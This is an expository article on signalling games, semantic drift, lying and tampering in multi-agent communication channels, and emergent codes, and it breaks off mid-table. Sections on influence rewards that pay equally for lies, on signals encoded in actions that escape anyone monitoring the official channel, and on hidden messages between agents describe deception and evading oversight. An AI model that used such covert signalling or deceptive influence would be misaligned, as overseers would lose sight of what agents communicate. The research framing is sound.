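# Manipulation and semantic drift of communication channels in multi-agent systems

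## What a signal is and how it gets a meaning

A multi-agent system is a set of programs that act in the same environment, where what one does affects how the others fare. Many of these systems include a channel, which is any route by which one program's output reaches another, such as a line of text, a list of numbers, a file, or a shared board. Researchers study where the meaning of the messages comes from, how it changes, and how someone can exploit it. Semantic drift is a gradual change in what a message stands for, or in what it leads its reader to do, while the message itself may look the same. Signal manipulation is choosing or altering messages so that a reader acts on a false or misleading interpretation. Both definitions assume that messages already have meanings. Philosophers and game theorists had a workable account of such meaning decades before anyone trained neural networks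 to communicate with each other.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent here is a program that observes, acts and may learn. Its policy is the rule it acts by. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, write a policy as a function that gives the probability of each available action for each possible observation. A reward is a number the agent receives depending on how things turn out. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than early ones. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, contrast reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where the program's output is compared directly with the known correct answer. A reinforcement learner learns only whether it succeeded or failed, and has to find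 out by trial which actions were responsible.

A language-model agent combines a language model, which is a neural network trained on a large body of text to continue a text, with tools and some form of memory. Its messages are in English or another human language, so they have a meaning before the first exchange. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the symbols reinforcement learners send usually have no meaning at the start. Theory begins with symbols of this kind, whose meaning has to come from the exchange itself.

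Lowe and colleagues divide an agent's actions into those that change the environment and those that only communicate. A communicating action's only direct effect is that another agent observes it, so it can achieve something only through that agent's response.

### Lewis's signalling game

People can settle the meaning of a new sign by agreement, but they need a language in which to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) cites Bertrand Russell's remark that it is hard to imagine a parliament of speechless elders resolving to call a cow a cow. The philosopher David Lewis offered a way around this problem in his book *Convention* (1969), where he wanted to defend the notion of conventions of meaning against W. V. Quine. As Planer and Godfrey-Smith explain in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (2020), he used a simple model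 of two paired behaviours, making a sign and interpreting it.

His example was the lantern code of the American Revolution. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) gives a version in which the sexton of the Old North Church sees whether the British soldiers stay home, set out by land or set out by sea, and hangs no lantern, one lantern or two. Paul Revere sees the lanterns but not the soldiers, and either goes home, warns the countryside of an attack by land, or warns of one by sea. Both men receive a payoff of 8 if Revere's act fits what the soldiers are doing, and 0 otherwise.

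The basic signalling game has four parts: a set of states, one of which obtains; a set of messages; a set of acts; and a payoff, the same for both players, that depends on whether the act fits the state. The sender observes the state and sends a message; the receiver observes only the message and acts. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) calls the mapping from states to messages the sender's rule and the mapping from messages to acts the receiver's rule. Together, the two rules make up a code. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, credits this game with shaping much of the computer-science research on languages that agents develop for themselves.

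Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, works through the smallest interesting case, with two equally likely states, two messages (call them A and B) and two acts. Act 1 is right in state 1 and act 2 in state 2. If the sender always uses different messages for different states, and the receiver always answers different messages with different acts, each has just two rules to choose from. With a payoff of 1 for a fitting act, the results are these:

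| | Receiver: A → act 1, B → act 2 | Receiver: A → act 2, B → act 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender: state 1 → A, state 2 → B** | 1 | 0 |
| **Sender: state 1 → B, state 2 → A** | 0 | 1 |

Two of the four combinations work perfectly, and Lewis called a perfect combination of this kind a signalling system. Message A stands for state 1 in one of them and state 2 in the other. Swapping the messages in both rules at once leaves every payoff unchanged, so nothing about A suits it to state 1, and the symbol alone doesn't reveal which state it stands for.

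Each signalling system is also a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who changes rules alone does worse; here, the payoff falls from 1 to 0. There are also equilibria in which the messages mean nothing. Suppose the sender sends A whatever the state, and the receiver does act 1 whatever the message. They succeed half the time, by luck, and neither can do better by changing alone, because the message gives the receiver no information and the receiver would ignore any information the sender added. Blume and colleagues also describe equilibria of this sort in Lewis's own game.

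Skyrms describes a process that lets two learners develop a signalling system from nothing. It requires almost no intelligence and is about the simplest form of reinforcement learning. The sender has an urn of coloured balls for each state, with one colour per message, and the receiver has an urn for each message, with one colour per act. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the matching message. The receiver then draws from the urn for that message and performs the matching act. If the act fits the state, each adds another ball of the same colour to the urn it drew from. For two equally likely states, mathematicians have proved that this process ends in a signalling system with probability one, though chance determines which of the two possible systems it is.

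### Convention

The lantern code is a convention in Lewis's sense. His first, rough definition of a convention is a regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. Driving on the right is the standard example. His refined definition, given in full in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that a different regularity could have served instead and that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

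A trained policy probably does not meet this requirement, and an urn of coloured balls does not, because it has no expectations about anyone. Lewis held that even a child who conforms without a reason for doing so is not party to the convention. Critics have thought the requirement too demanding even for people. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is surely still conventional, and Burge concluded that a convention's arbitrariness depends on the situation, and that nobody needs to be aware of it. Skyrms replaced the rational players with natural selection or simple learning.

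For machines, the useful notion of convention is the weaker one, a code that persists because each agent does best by following it as long as the others do. This keeps the part of Lewis's account that matters for drift. If a code lasts only because each side's rule suits the other's, a change in one rule changes what the other side has reason to do, and neither side has a separate definition of the signals to go back to.

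### The two halves of meaning

The meaning of a message in this game consists of how the sender uses it and how the receiver responds to it. In a signalling system the two match, so the distinction is easy to miss.

In the top right cell of the table, the sender always sends A in state 1 and B in state 2, and the receiver always answers A with act 2 and B with act 1. Anyone who knows the sender's rule can infer the state from the message, and anyone who knows the receiver's rule can predict the act from it, yet the act is wrong every time. Skyrms remarks that the messages carry plenty of information about both the state and the act, though it seems natural to say that none of it has been transmitted.

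Shea and colleagues use cases like this to distinguish a message's informational content from its functional content. The informational content is the list of probabilities of the states, given the message. For A in the example, the list is (1, 0), which means state 1 is certain. This content depends on the sender's rule and on how common each state is, but not on the receiver. Functional content depends on both the sender and the receiver. It is the state that, paired with the receiver's response, helps keep both rules in use. They give the example of a vervet monkey's alarm call, which sends other monkeys running for cover. Many calls may be false alarms, so a call may be rather poor evidence of a snake. Its functional content is still "snake", because the times when there was a real snake made calling and running worthwhile.

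Functional content exists, by definition, only when the system is at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains. This limits its use for learning agents, because while two agents' policies are still changing, their messages can carry information about the world without having functional content. We can still describe how the sender uses a message and how the receiver responds, but the message may have no single meaning.

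### Measuring the link

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) gave the standard way to measure how closely a message tracks something else. Shannon treated meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem of sending messages by telegraph and telephone. His unit is the bit, the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities.

The mutual information between states and messages is the number of bits by which learning the message reduces uncertainty about the state, on average. Write p(s, m) for the probability that state s and message m occur together, and p(s) and p(m) for their separate probabilities. Then

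I(S; M) = Σ p(s, m) × log₂( p(s, m) / (p(s) p(m)) ),

where the sum runs over every pair of a state and a message. If the two are unrelated, p(s, m) equals p(s) p(m), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total.

Suppose two states are equally likely, and the sender always sends A in state 1 and B in state 2. Each of these pairs then has probability 0.5, compared with 0.25 if the signal were independent of the state. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. Weighting this logarithm by each pair's probability and adding the results gives 1 bit of mutual information.

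If the sender is right 90% of the time in each state, the two correct pairs each have a probability of 0.45, a ratio of 1.8 and a logarithm of about 0.848. The two incorrect pairs each have a probability of 0.05, a ratio of 0.2 and a logarithm of about −2.322. The total is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322, or about 0.53 bits. The binary entropy function in MacKay's textbook (2003), which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question, gives the same result in fewer steps. With an error rate of 10%, 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remain. One error in ten therefore removes nearly half the information, because the receiver cannot tell which message is wrong.

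Mutual information measures how closely messages and states are linked, but not which message goes with which state. A sender who is wrong every time therefore also scores a full bit, because a message that is reliably wrong identifies the state as well as one that is reliably right. For the same reason, the score would not change if a code flipped into its opposite.

A strong dependence between an agent's messages and its own observations or actions also does not show that the messages affect the other agent. Lowe and colleagues call the dependence "positive signaling" and the effect on the other agent "positive listening". Positive signaling can develop without positive listening, even though the sender would seem to have nothing to gain from it. They trained pairs of agents on games whose payoffs changed at random each round. Both agents saw the payoffs, exchanged messages, and then acted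 simultaneously. In the two-action games, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was about 0.20, as though the agents had learned to announce their intentions.

They had not. When the experimenters made the messages useless by replacing each one in transit with a random one, the figure was again about 0.20. In 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games, changing the message had almost no effect on what the other agent did. The figure stayed at that level because the same network layers fed both the action and the message. Those layers had learned to sort situations by the action to take, so the messages were sorted in the same way. With separate networks for actions and messages, the figure dropped to 0.03. Lowe and colleagues do not claim that this is common, only that it could happen wherever agents share layers in this way. Even so,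 the experiment shows that the sender's behaviour alone is not enough to establish communication. Nor is the receiver's, since a receiver may change its action with every message while the sender picks messages at random.

### Three ways a message can fail

Suppose Revere sees one lantern and warns of an attack by land, but the soldiers arrive by sea. The fault may lie in the code, in the sexton, or in what happened to the lanterns after he hung them.

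The code may have drifted. Perhaps the sexton has gradually come to use one lantern for any small force, however it travels, while Revere still responds in the old way, and neither intends any harm. If Revere's responses shift in step with the sexton's usage, the two still communicate successfully, and only a third person who learned the original code misreads the signals. Some codes are more vulnerable to drift than others. Huttegger (2007) found that perfect communication is stable under standard models of evolution, whereas partial communication can arise but is unstable under neutral drift, the build-up of random changes that put nobody at a disadvantage.

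The sexton may also be misleading Revere. This works only if the code is intact, because one lantern deceives Revere only if he still takes it to mean "by land". Lewis noted that someone who lies in Welsh is using Welsh but violating its convention. In his game the sender has no motive to lie, because the sender and receiver share the same payoffs. The motive appears when their interests differ, which can happen even in cheap-talk games, where messages are non-binding and don't directly affect payoffs. The lie is not false by the measure of informational content, since if a sender always sends A in state 2, A carries the information that state 2 obtains. Calling it false requires a standard outside the sender's present habits, such as the convention or the functional content. If the receiver catches on and adjusts, repeated lying can change the meaning of A, leaving the pair in the opposite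 signalling system, where A is an honest report of state 2.

The last possibility is that someone climbed the tower and took a lantern down. The sexton and Revere both followed the code, but Revere received a different message from the one the sexton sent. Shannon's diagram of a communication system represents such changes with a noise source between transmitter and receiver. But noise alters messages regardless of their content, while a person can choose to alter the one that matters.

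These cases look the same to Revere. Any of them could turn a perfect signal into one that is right nine times in ten, and in each case the mutual information between the soldiers' movements and the lanterns he sees would be 0.53 bits. Comparing the lanterns as hung with the lanterns as seen would expose the tampering, but it would not distinguish a lying sexton from one whose usage had drifted, because in both cases Revere sees the lanterns exactly as the sexton hung them.

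## How a message becomes part of another agent's environment

Revere has no direct access to the sexton's rule for hanging lanterns, so he cannot tell whether the rule has drifted or the sexton is lying. He sees the lanterns as he sees the weather, and can only learn which events tend to accompany them. Formal models of agent teams likewise treat messages as part of what an agent observes. The sender's habits are therefore part of the receiver's environment, and they can change while everything else stays the same.

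### The model

The usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. No agent sees the whole situation, and each chooses its acts from what it has seen itself. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, illustrate it with two robots that have to meet on a grid as soon as possible, although neither can see the other. For two agents, the model has these parts:

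- S, the possible states of the world (here, the positions of both robots);
- A₁ and A₂, the acts open to each agent;
- P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the probability that acts a₁ and a₂ turn state s into state s′;
- R, a reward that the agents share;
- Ω₁ and Ω₂, the possible observations, and O, the probability of each pair of observations given the states and acts;
- T, the number of steps.

Goldman and Zilberstein first presented the version with communication in 2003. It adds a set of messages, Σ, and a cost for sending each one. At every step, the agents act, observe, and then send messages, which arrive immediately. Each agent has one rule for choosing actions and another for choosing messages, and both depend on what it has observed and the messages it has received so far.

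P does not include messages. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, build a very similar model, in which a message changes only what its receivers believe. At each step, an agent updates its beliefs after observing and uses them to choose a message. It then updates its beliefs again after reading the messages and uses them to choose an act. Pynadath and Tambe acknowledge that the line between acts and messages is sometimes blurry in practice.

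In some problems, a message can be treated formally as an ordinary action that gives another agent an observation. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that a problem with messages is equivalent to one without them when the two agents' observations together reveal the whole state, all messages carry the same penalty, and each message simply reports an observation. Their proof adds one bit to the state. When the bit is 1, each agent acts by presenting its latest observation, and the only effects are that the other agent observes it and the bit returns to 0.

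Both models assume that the agents understand each other's messages from the start, so neither explains how messages get their meaning. In both, a planner can work out all the rules together in advance. A robot that receives a pair of coordinates can act on them because the same plan covers sending and reading them, but agents that learn separately have no such plan.

### The sender as one of the receiver's sensors

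Suppose agent 1 sends and agent 2 receives. Write π₁(m | o₁) for the probability that the sender emits message m after observing o₁. Leaving out the acts to keep the formula short, the receiver gets observation o₂ together with message m with probability

Õ(o₂, m | s) = Σ O(o₁, o₂ | s) × π₁(m | o₁),

where the sum runs over everything the sender might have observed. This has the same form as O, the part of the model that describes the agents' sensors. To the receiver, the sender is one more sensor, except that the sender's accuracy depends on a policy. A noisy channel, such as the one in *Effective Communications* (2021), adds one more factor, the probability that the message m arrives as some other message. Drift, lies and tampering all change the probability of receiving a given message in a given state, and that probability is all the receiver can learn from its own experience.

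Take two equally likely states and a sender who picks the right message 90% of the time. After receiving A, the receiver should believe that state 1 obtains with probability

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If the sender's accuracy falls to 60%, the same calculation gives 0.6. The mutual information between states and messages drops from 0.53 bits to 0.03, even though the two states are as common as before, the channel still delivers every message intact, and A looks the same.

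How much this matters depends on the receiver's alternatives. Suppose the receiver scores 1 for a correct action, 0 for a wrong one, and a guaranteed 0.7 for waiting. It should follow the messages if the sender is right 90% of the time, but wait if that falls to 60%. A receiver that keeps following the messages after the drop averages 0.6 per round instead of 0.7, and it can't detect the change from the messages alone.

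### Why learning becomes non-stationary

Learning methods for a single agent usually assume a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same probability of each result. In a Dec-POMDP, this assumption fails for each learner even when the functions P and O are stationary, because Õ contains the other agent's policy, which is also changing. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) lists non-stationarity among the persistent problems of multi-agent learning.

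A receiver that judges a sender by its past accuracy can miss a decline or mistake bad luck for one, and no choice of how many recent messages to count avoids both errors. Suppose a receiver has seen 1,000 messages with 90% accuracy, followed by 100 with 60%. If it averages over all of them, it estimates the sender's accuracy at 87% and keeps trusting it. If it counts only the last 20 messages, a sender that is still 90% accurate will score 80% or worse about one time in eight by chance.

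Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to send each other messages. They disabled experience replay, the then-standard practice of storing past experience and training on it repeatedly, because experience gathered with an earlier version of a partner can be obsolete. They also note that agents learning independently may never converge, although the approach has often worked well in practice.

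### How reward reaches the sender

The reward depends on states and acts, so a costless message can earn something only by changing what the receiver does. If π₂(a | m) is the probability that the receiver answers message m with act a, and r(s, a) is the payoff, then the value of sending m in state s is

Q(s, m) = Σ π₂(a | m) × r(s, a),

summed over the receiver's acts. Suppose state 1 obtains, and only act 1 pays. If the receiver answers A with act 1 nine times in ten, sending A is worth 0.9. If the receiver ignores messages and picks acts at random, A and B are both worth 0.5 and the sender has no reason to prefer either. If the receiver has the code backwards, the message that used to be right is now the worse choice. A sender learns what its messages accomplish in the way a robot learns what its motors do, and no part of this requires the messages to be accurate.

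Communication is hard to learn at first. Foerster and colleagues point out that even a useful message earns the sender no reward unless the receiver already interprets it correctly, and that this failure discourages the sender from trying the message again.

They use a small game to show how bad this can get. Two agents each see a random bit, s₁ and s₂. The first sends the second a one-bit message, and the second then chooses an act a₂, which is either 1 or 2. The reward is +1 if s₁ + s₂ + a₂ is even and −1 if it is odd. Until the receiver can use the message to learn s₁, each of its acts earns +1 and −1 equally often, for an average of zero. Every message therefore also earns the sender an average of zero, so on average reward doesn't push the sender toward any message, even though a perfect code exists.

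### Two training schemes

Foerster and colleagues compared two ways of training such agents. Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) leaves the sender in the position just described. Each agent's network estimates the future reward of every act and message. The agent usually picks the options with the highest estimates but sometimes picks one at random, improving its messages by trial and error.

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) makes use of the experimenters' control over both networks during training. During this phase, the message is a real number that passes directly from the sender's network into the receiver's. Training a neural network involves computing a gradient, which indicates how each internal quantity should change to reduce the error. In DIAL, the gradient is computed from the receiver's error back through the channel and into the sender's network, so the sender receives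 information about which way the message should have moved as well as whether it failed. In the game with two bits, this gradient depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the updates no longer cancel out.

After training, the agents can exchange only discrete messages, so DIAL turns any value above zero into a 1 and the rest into a 0. To prepare the agents for this, DIAL adds random noise to their messages during training, a step that Foerster and colleagues found essential. The noise makes small differences between values unreliable, so the senders learn to use values near the two extremes.

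Their first test was a riddle about prisoners who enter a room one at a time, in random order, and can leave a light bulb on or off. They go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited. With three prisoners, both RIAL and DIAL found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. In another game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit, sent one bit per step, and then had to name the other's digit. DIAL reached optimal performance when the agents shared a network, while RIAL failed to learn.

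DIAL has this advantage only with access to the inside of both networks. A team of robots trained in one simulator can provide that access, but two companies' agents meeting on the internet normally cannot, so they can learn only from the consequences of their messages. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) observes that both schemes were first tested on small, fully cooperative teams.

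### Rewarding influence

When agents have separate interests, the reward for communicating may be too weak to get a code started. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for messages that changed what others did. For each receiver j, the sender earns

D_KL[ p(a_j | m, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ],

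where s_j is what receiver j can see. The first distribution gives the receiver's probable acts after the message actually sent. The second averages over the messages the sender might have sent instead. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first departs from the second.

Suppose a receiver chooses act 1 nine times in ten after A and one time in ten after B, and the two messages are equally likely, so it chooses act 1 half the time overall. Using base-2 logarithms, the reward for sending A is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. This is the same sum as for the 90% sender, but the probabilities now describe the receiver's rule. The sender gets the same reward for a lie as for an honest report.

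Jaques and colleagues argue that useless messages will nevertheless disappear, because a receiver's action policy learns only from rewards in the environment and so will learn to ignore messages that don't help it. They tested this in two games where agents collect apples and are tempted to free-ride on each other. Agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more in total for most of the training. In one of the games, the best results came when the message policy was trained on the influence reward alone. Agents who were more open to influence also earned more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.34 across 100 training conditions. But conditions that happened to favour learning in general could produce the same pattern.

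The argument assumes that the receiver has the time and ability to relearn. Jaques and colleagues say that a liar loses influence over repeated encounters, but perhaps not in a single one. A receiver whose rule no longer changes would be exposed for even longer.

Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, have a different worry, that pressure to change a listener's immediate behaviour turns messages into mere commands. People absorb a great deal of information without acting on it immediately. In the paper's design, the listener first uses the message to predict what it will see later and then acts on the prediction, so hearing about an object has much the same effect as seeing it. The design assumes a trustworthy speaker, because a false message would affect the listener much as a false observation would.

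### Testing whether anyone is listening

An agent can also send informative messages that no other agent uses. In the experiment by Lowe and colleagues, agents seemed to announce their next actions, but they showed positive signaling without positive listening. Formally, positive listening requires only that at least one message would change the receiver's expected course of action, compared with a blank message.

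In the two-action games, the announcements appeared even when the experimenters never trained the message output. The mutual information between messages and acts was still about 0.17 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with the usual 0.20. The receivers also had little to gain from listening. Lowe and colleagues trained a separate network to predict an agent's act, and it did about as well without the message because it could predict the act from the payoffs, which both agents could see.

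Their own measure, the causal influence of communication, relies on intervention. The experimenter takes one game, substitutes each possible message in turn while holding everything else the receiver observes fixed, and records how the probabilities of the receiver's acts change. The experimenter uses these probabilities to compute the mutual information between message and act in that game, then averages the result over many games.

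Averaging last matters because pooling the rounds first can hide a message's influence. Suppose one agent always announces its act truthfully, the other always picks the best reply, and the payoffs change at random every round. The best reply to any given announcement will be act 1 in half the rounds and act 2 in the other half, so announcements and replies look unrelated when pooled over all rounds, even though the second agent relies on every announcement.

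Cutting the channel after training is a poor test of whether agents use it. A neural network may perform badly on any unfamiliar input, so the reward can drop even if the messages carried no information. Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without, both from scratch. A higher reward with the channel shows that the agents use it, but they may also be using it when the rewards are equal, since the agents without a channel may have found another way to coordinate.

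Lazaridou and Baroni report that, of these measures, only high causal influence is both necessary and sufficient for positive listening. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand and adds a version that accounts for the listener's sensitivity. A command, an honest report and a successful lie can all have equally high causal influence.

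### Signals carried by acts

Agents can communicate without a dedicated channel. In a Dec-POMDP, one agent's actions can affect what another observes, and Goldman and Zilberstein call this indirect communication. In their example, two robots might agree to meet at one place if robot 1 sees robot 2 at a certain location, and at another place otherwise, so robot 2's position serves as a message.

Such codes can also develop without any agreement. In one experiment, Jaques and colleagues rewarded an agent for influencing others through its actions alone. In one run they examined closely, this agent moved only when it was pursuing an apple and otherwise stood still. Movement thus came to signal that there were apples and stillness that there were none, so another agent could infer from the movement that there was an apple beyond its own field of view.

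An agent can leave a signal in the environment that others read after it has gone. In the three-prisoner version of the light bulb game, where the prisoners could communicate only through the bulb, the agents learned to use its on and off states to record whether one or two of them had already visited. Shared files and boards work the same way but can hold much longer messages.

*Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) describes the general case, in which a controller encodes a message in a sequence of acts and an observer decodes it from the resulting states. Signalling this way often makes the controller worse at its main task, because the acts that encode the message may not be the best ones for the task. Anyone who monitors only the official channel will miss these signals.

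### Language-model agents

Researchers have applied the model to language-model agents with few changes. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) adds a vocabulary of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and a limit on the context (the text a language model can take into account at one time). Each agent keeps its own context, and communicating is part of its action. In *Learn as Individuals, Evolve as a Team* (2025), agents do household jobs, and each observation combines what the agent perceives with what the others have told it. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), a message arrives one step after it is sent, and sending it takes time that the agent could have spent working.

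The notation separates observations from messages more clearly than the agent does. When a language model receives both as text in the same context, its next action can depend on any part of that text. A teammate's message about where an apple is can keep affecting decisions long after someone has moved the apple.

A language model can seem like a changing partner even when its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout a job. Its context grows with every exchange, so it may send a different message in the same situation at step 50 than at step 5. The model is still applying one fixed rule, but to a longer history, and a receiver that knew that whole history could allow for it. The receiver has only its own context, however, so the sender may seem to have changed its usage. The rule itself changes if developers train the agents together or replace one model with another.

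The causal tests also apply to language model agents. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) replays recorded games between language models and recomputes the probability of each action after changing only the partner's current message. Other researchers apply the idea to agents that exchange internal vectors, which people cannot read. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) replaces a message with one of about the same length that the sender produced for a different test question. This separates the effect of the content from the effect of receiving any message at all. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) changes a fact that only the sender has, and with it the correct answer, while keeping the receiver's own context the same. If the receiver's answer follows the change, the information must have come through the channel.

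## Codes that agents invent from scratch

A causal test can show that a receiver relies on a message, but not what the message is about. A message's content is especially hard to determine when the agents have built their own code from meaningless symbols. Researchers have misread such codes even when the agents used them almost perfectly.

The best-known experiments date from 2016 to 2019 and used networks that were tiny by current standards. Researchers still use the same games, usually with networks trained from scratch, and have since found some of the same effects. Language models can play these games too, but Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* that they are poor subjects for studying why a code acquires structure, because they have already learned a human language.

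### The referential game

Most of this work uses a version of Lewis's signalling game called the referential game, which *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) still describes as a standard benchmark. A round goes like this:

1. The experimenter's program draws two or more objects, often pictures, and picks one as the target. The others are distractors.
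2. The sender sees the target and, in some versions, the distractors too.
3. The sender chooses one or more symbols from a fixed vocabulary.
4. The receiver sees the symbols and the candidate objects, in random order, and picks one object.
5. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the receiver picked the target, and 0 if it did not.

The random order prevents the agents from using a symbol that just means "the one on the left".

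Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, had agents play this game with photographs. They used 100 photographs of each of 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car. The agents received each photograph only as a list of numbers produced by an existing image-recognition network. In each round, both agents received the same two photographs, showing different concepts, and the sender chose a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The agents shared no weights and learned only from whether each round succeeded.

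After 50,000 training games, the receiver picked the right photograph in 99% to 100% of test games. One type of sender, built to combine the two lists number by number, used up to 58 of its 100 symbols, while a more generic sender used only two.

To find out what the symbols meant, the researchers grouped the concepts by the symbol the sender used most often for each. They checked how well these groups matched 20 human-defined categories, such as animals and vehicles. At best, 46% of the concepts belonged to the most common category in their group, compared with about 19% by chance. Even the two-symbol code seemed to separate living things from non-living ones.

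In a second version, the agents saw different photographs of the same concepts, so the sender might see a Chihuahua while the receiver saw a Boston terrier. The agents still succeeded, and in comparable conditions the match with human categories rose from 41% to 45%. Lazaridou and colleagues took the results to suggest that the symbols captured general properties of the objects rather than low-level visual details.

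### Success on random noise

The two-symbol code is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Suppose one symbol meant "living" and the other "non-living", whatever the second picture showed. At least about half of random pairs would then contain two pictures with the same label, and the receiver would have to guess between them. Its success rate could hardly exceed 75%, yet these agents scored 99%. The sender must have compared the two pictures, so that a symbol meant something like "the one with more of this quality".

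Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both versions of the game with the type of sender that had used more symbols, and measured how similar any two pictures were in each agent's internal representation. In the version with identical photographs, the sender's and receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 after successful training, but each agent's similarities had a correlation of only 0.33 with those in the original input. For example, two pictures of avocados that were similar in the input became dissimilar inside the agents, while a cabin in a field and a telephone, which had almost nothing in common in the input, became nearly identical.

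The researchers then replaced the pictures with patterns of random numbers. Agents trained on identical photographs still succeeded 95% of the time, and agents trained on different photographs succeeded 87% of the time. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. When the researchers switched which pattern in a pair was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases, as it would if the sender were comparing the two.

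Random noise depicts no objects, so the agents didn't need to recognise any to succeed. The partial match with human categories may have arisen because pictures of similar things also tend to share colours and textures. The agents' code was excellent by the standards of Lewis's game, but their success rate could not show whether its symbols stood for animals or for some numerical difference that has no name in English. Translating a symbol as "living thing" would have seemed reasonable for the photographs, even though that translation made no sense when the agents used the symbol for random noise.

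This result is less strange than it sounds, because agents could win such games with something like a hash, a short code computed from a file that identifies the file without describing its contents. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) makes this point and uses a harder game, in which the sender sees only the target and the receiver must find it among 128 pictures. The sender can no longer compare two pictures, but the agents could still win with a sufficiently detailed hash.

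Lazaridou and colleagues had also tried to bring the code closer to English by having the sender spend about half its training learning the usual names of objects. Human volunteers who saw the word for the sender's symbol then chose the right picture 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the correct choices depended on loose associations, such as "dolphin" for a stretch of sea.

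### When symbols combine

A code is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Someone who knows "red apple" and "green pear" can understand "green apple" the first time they hear it. If a code lacks this property, agents must learn the meaning of each message separately.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, looked for compositional codes with a question-and-answer game. The answerer sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values, so there are 64 possible objects. The questioner has to report two of these attributes, and only it knows which two. In each of two rounds, it asks a one-symbol question and gets a one-symbol answer.

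In all three versions of the game, the agents answered perfectly about objects they had trained on. The researchers then tested them on new combinations of familiar attributes, where a random guess would get both attributes right one time in 16.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer's memory between questions | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 25.6% |
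| 3 | 12 | Kept | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | Erased | 74.4% |

With 64 answer symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers as an identifying number for the object, so the agents had no agreed number for a new object. With 12 answer symbols, exactly enough for one per colour, shape and style, the answerer still treated its two answers as a single codeword, and the second symbol meant nothing without the first. Symbols acquired consistent meanings only when the researchers cut the answer vocabulary to four and erased the answerer's memory after each exchange. Symbol 1 then always meant "blue" in reply to the question about colour and "triangle" in reply to the question about shape.

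*Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) notes that the percentages are rough because the researchers held back only about a dozen objects for testing. The last version also changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so the table cannot show how much each contributed. But a compositional code would have earned the full reward in every version. When other codes earned the same reward, the agents used those instead, because nothing in the reward favoured a code that people could read or extend.

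Bailey and colleagues conclude from later work that a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings is clearly necessary for compositional codes to develop. Periodically replacing receivers with untrained ones also helps, perhaps because newcomers learn a regular code faster. Longer messages seem to help too, but a larger vocabulary usually hinders compositional codes. Most senders in the studies they reviewed had fewer than about 6 million adjustable weights, and it is unclear whether the same methods would work in much larger networks.

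### Measuring compositionality

The most common measure of compositionality, apart from success on new combinations, is topographic similarity. It tests whether objects with similar attributes have similar messages. For every pair of objects i and j, the researcher calculates two distances:

- d_meaning(i, j), such as the number of attributes in which the objects differ;
- d_message(i, j), usually the number of symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other.

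Topographic similarity is the Spearman correlation between these two distances over all pairs. It compares rankings, so it is 1 if both distances put the pairs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

Take four objects that differ in colour and shape, and three codes for them:

| | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
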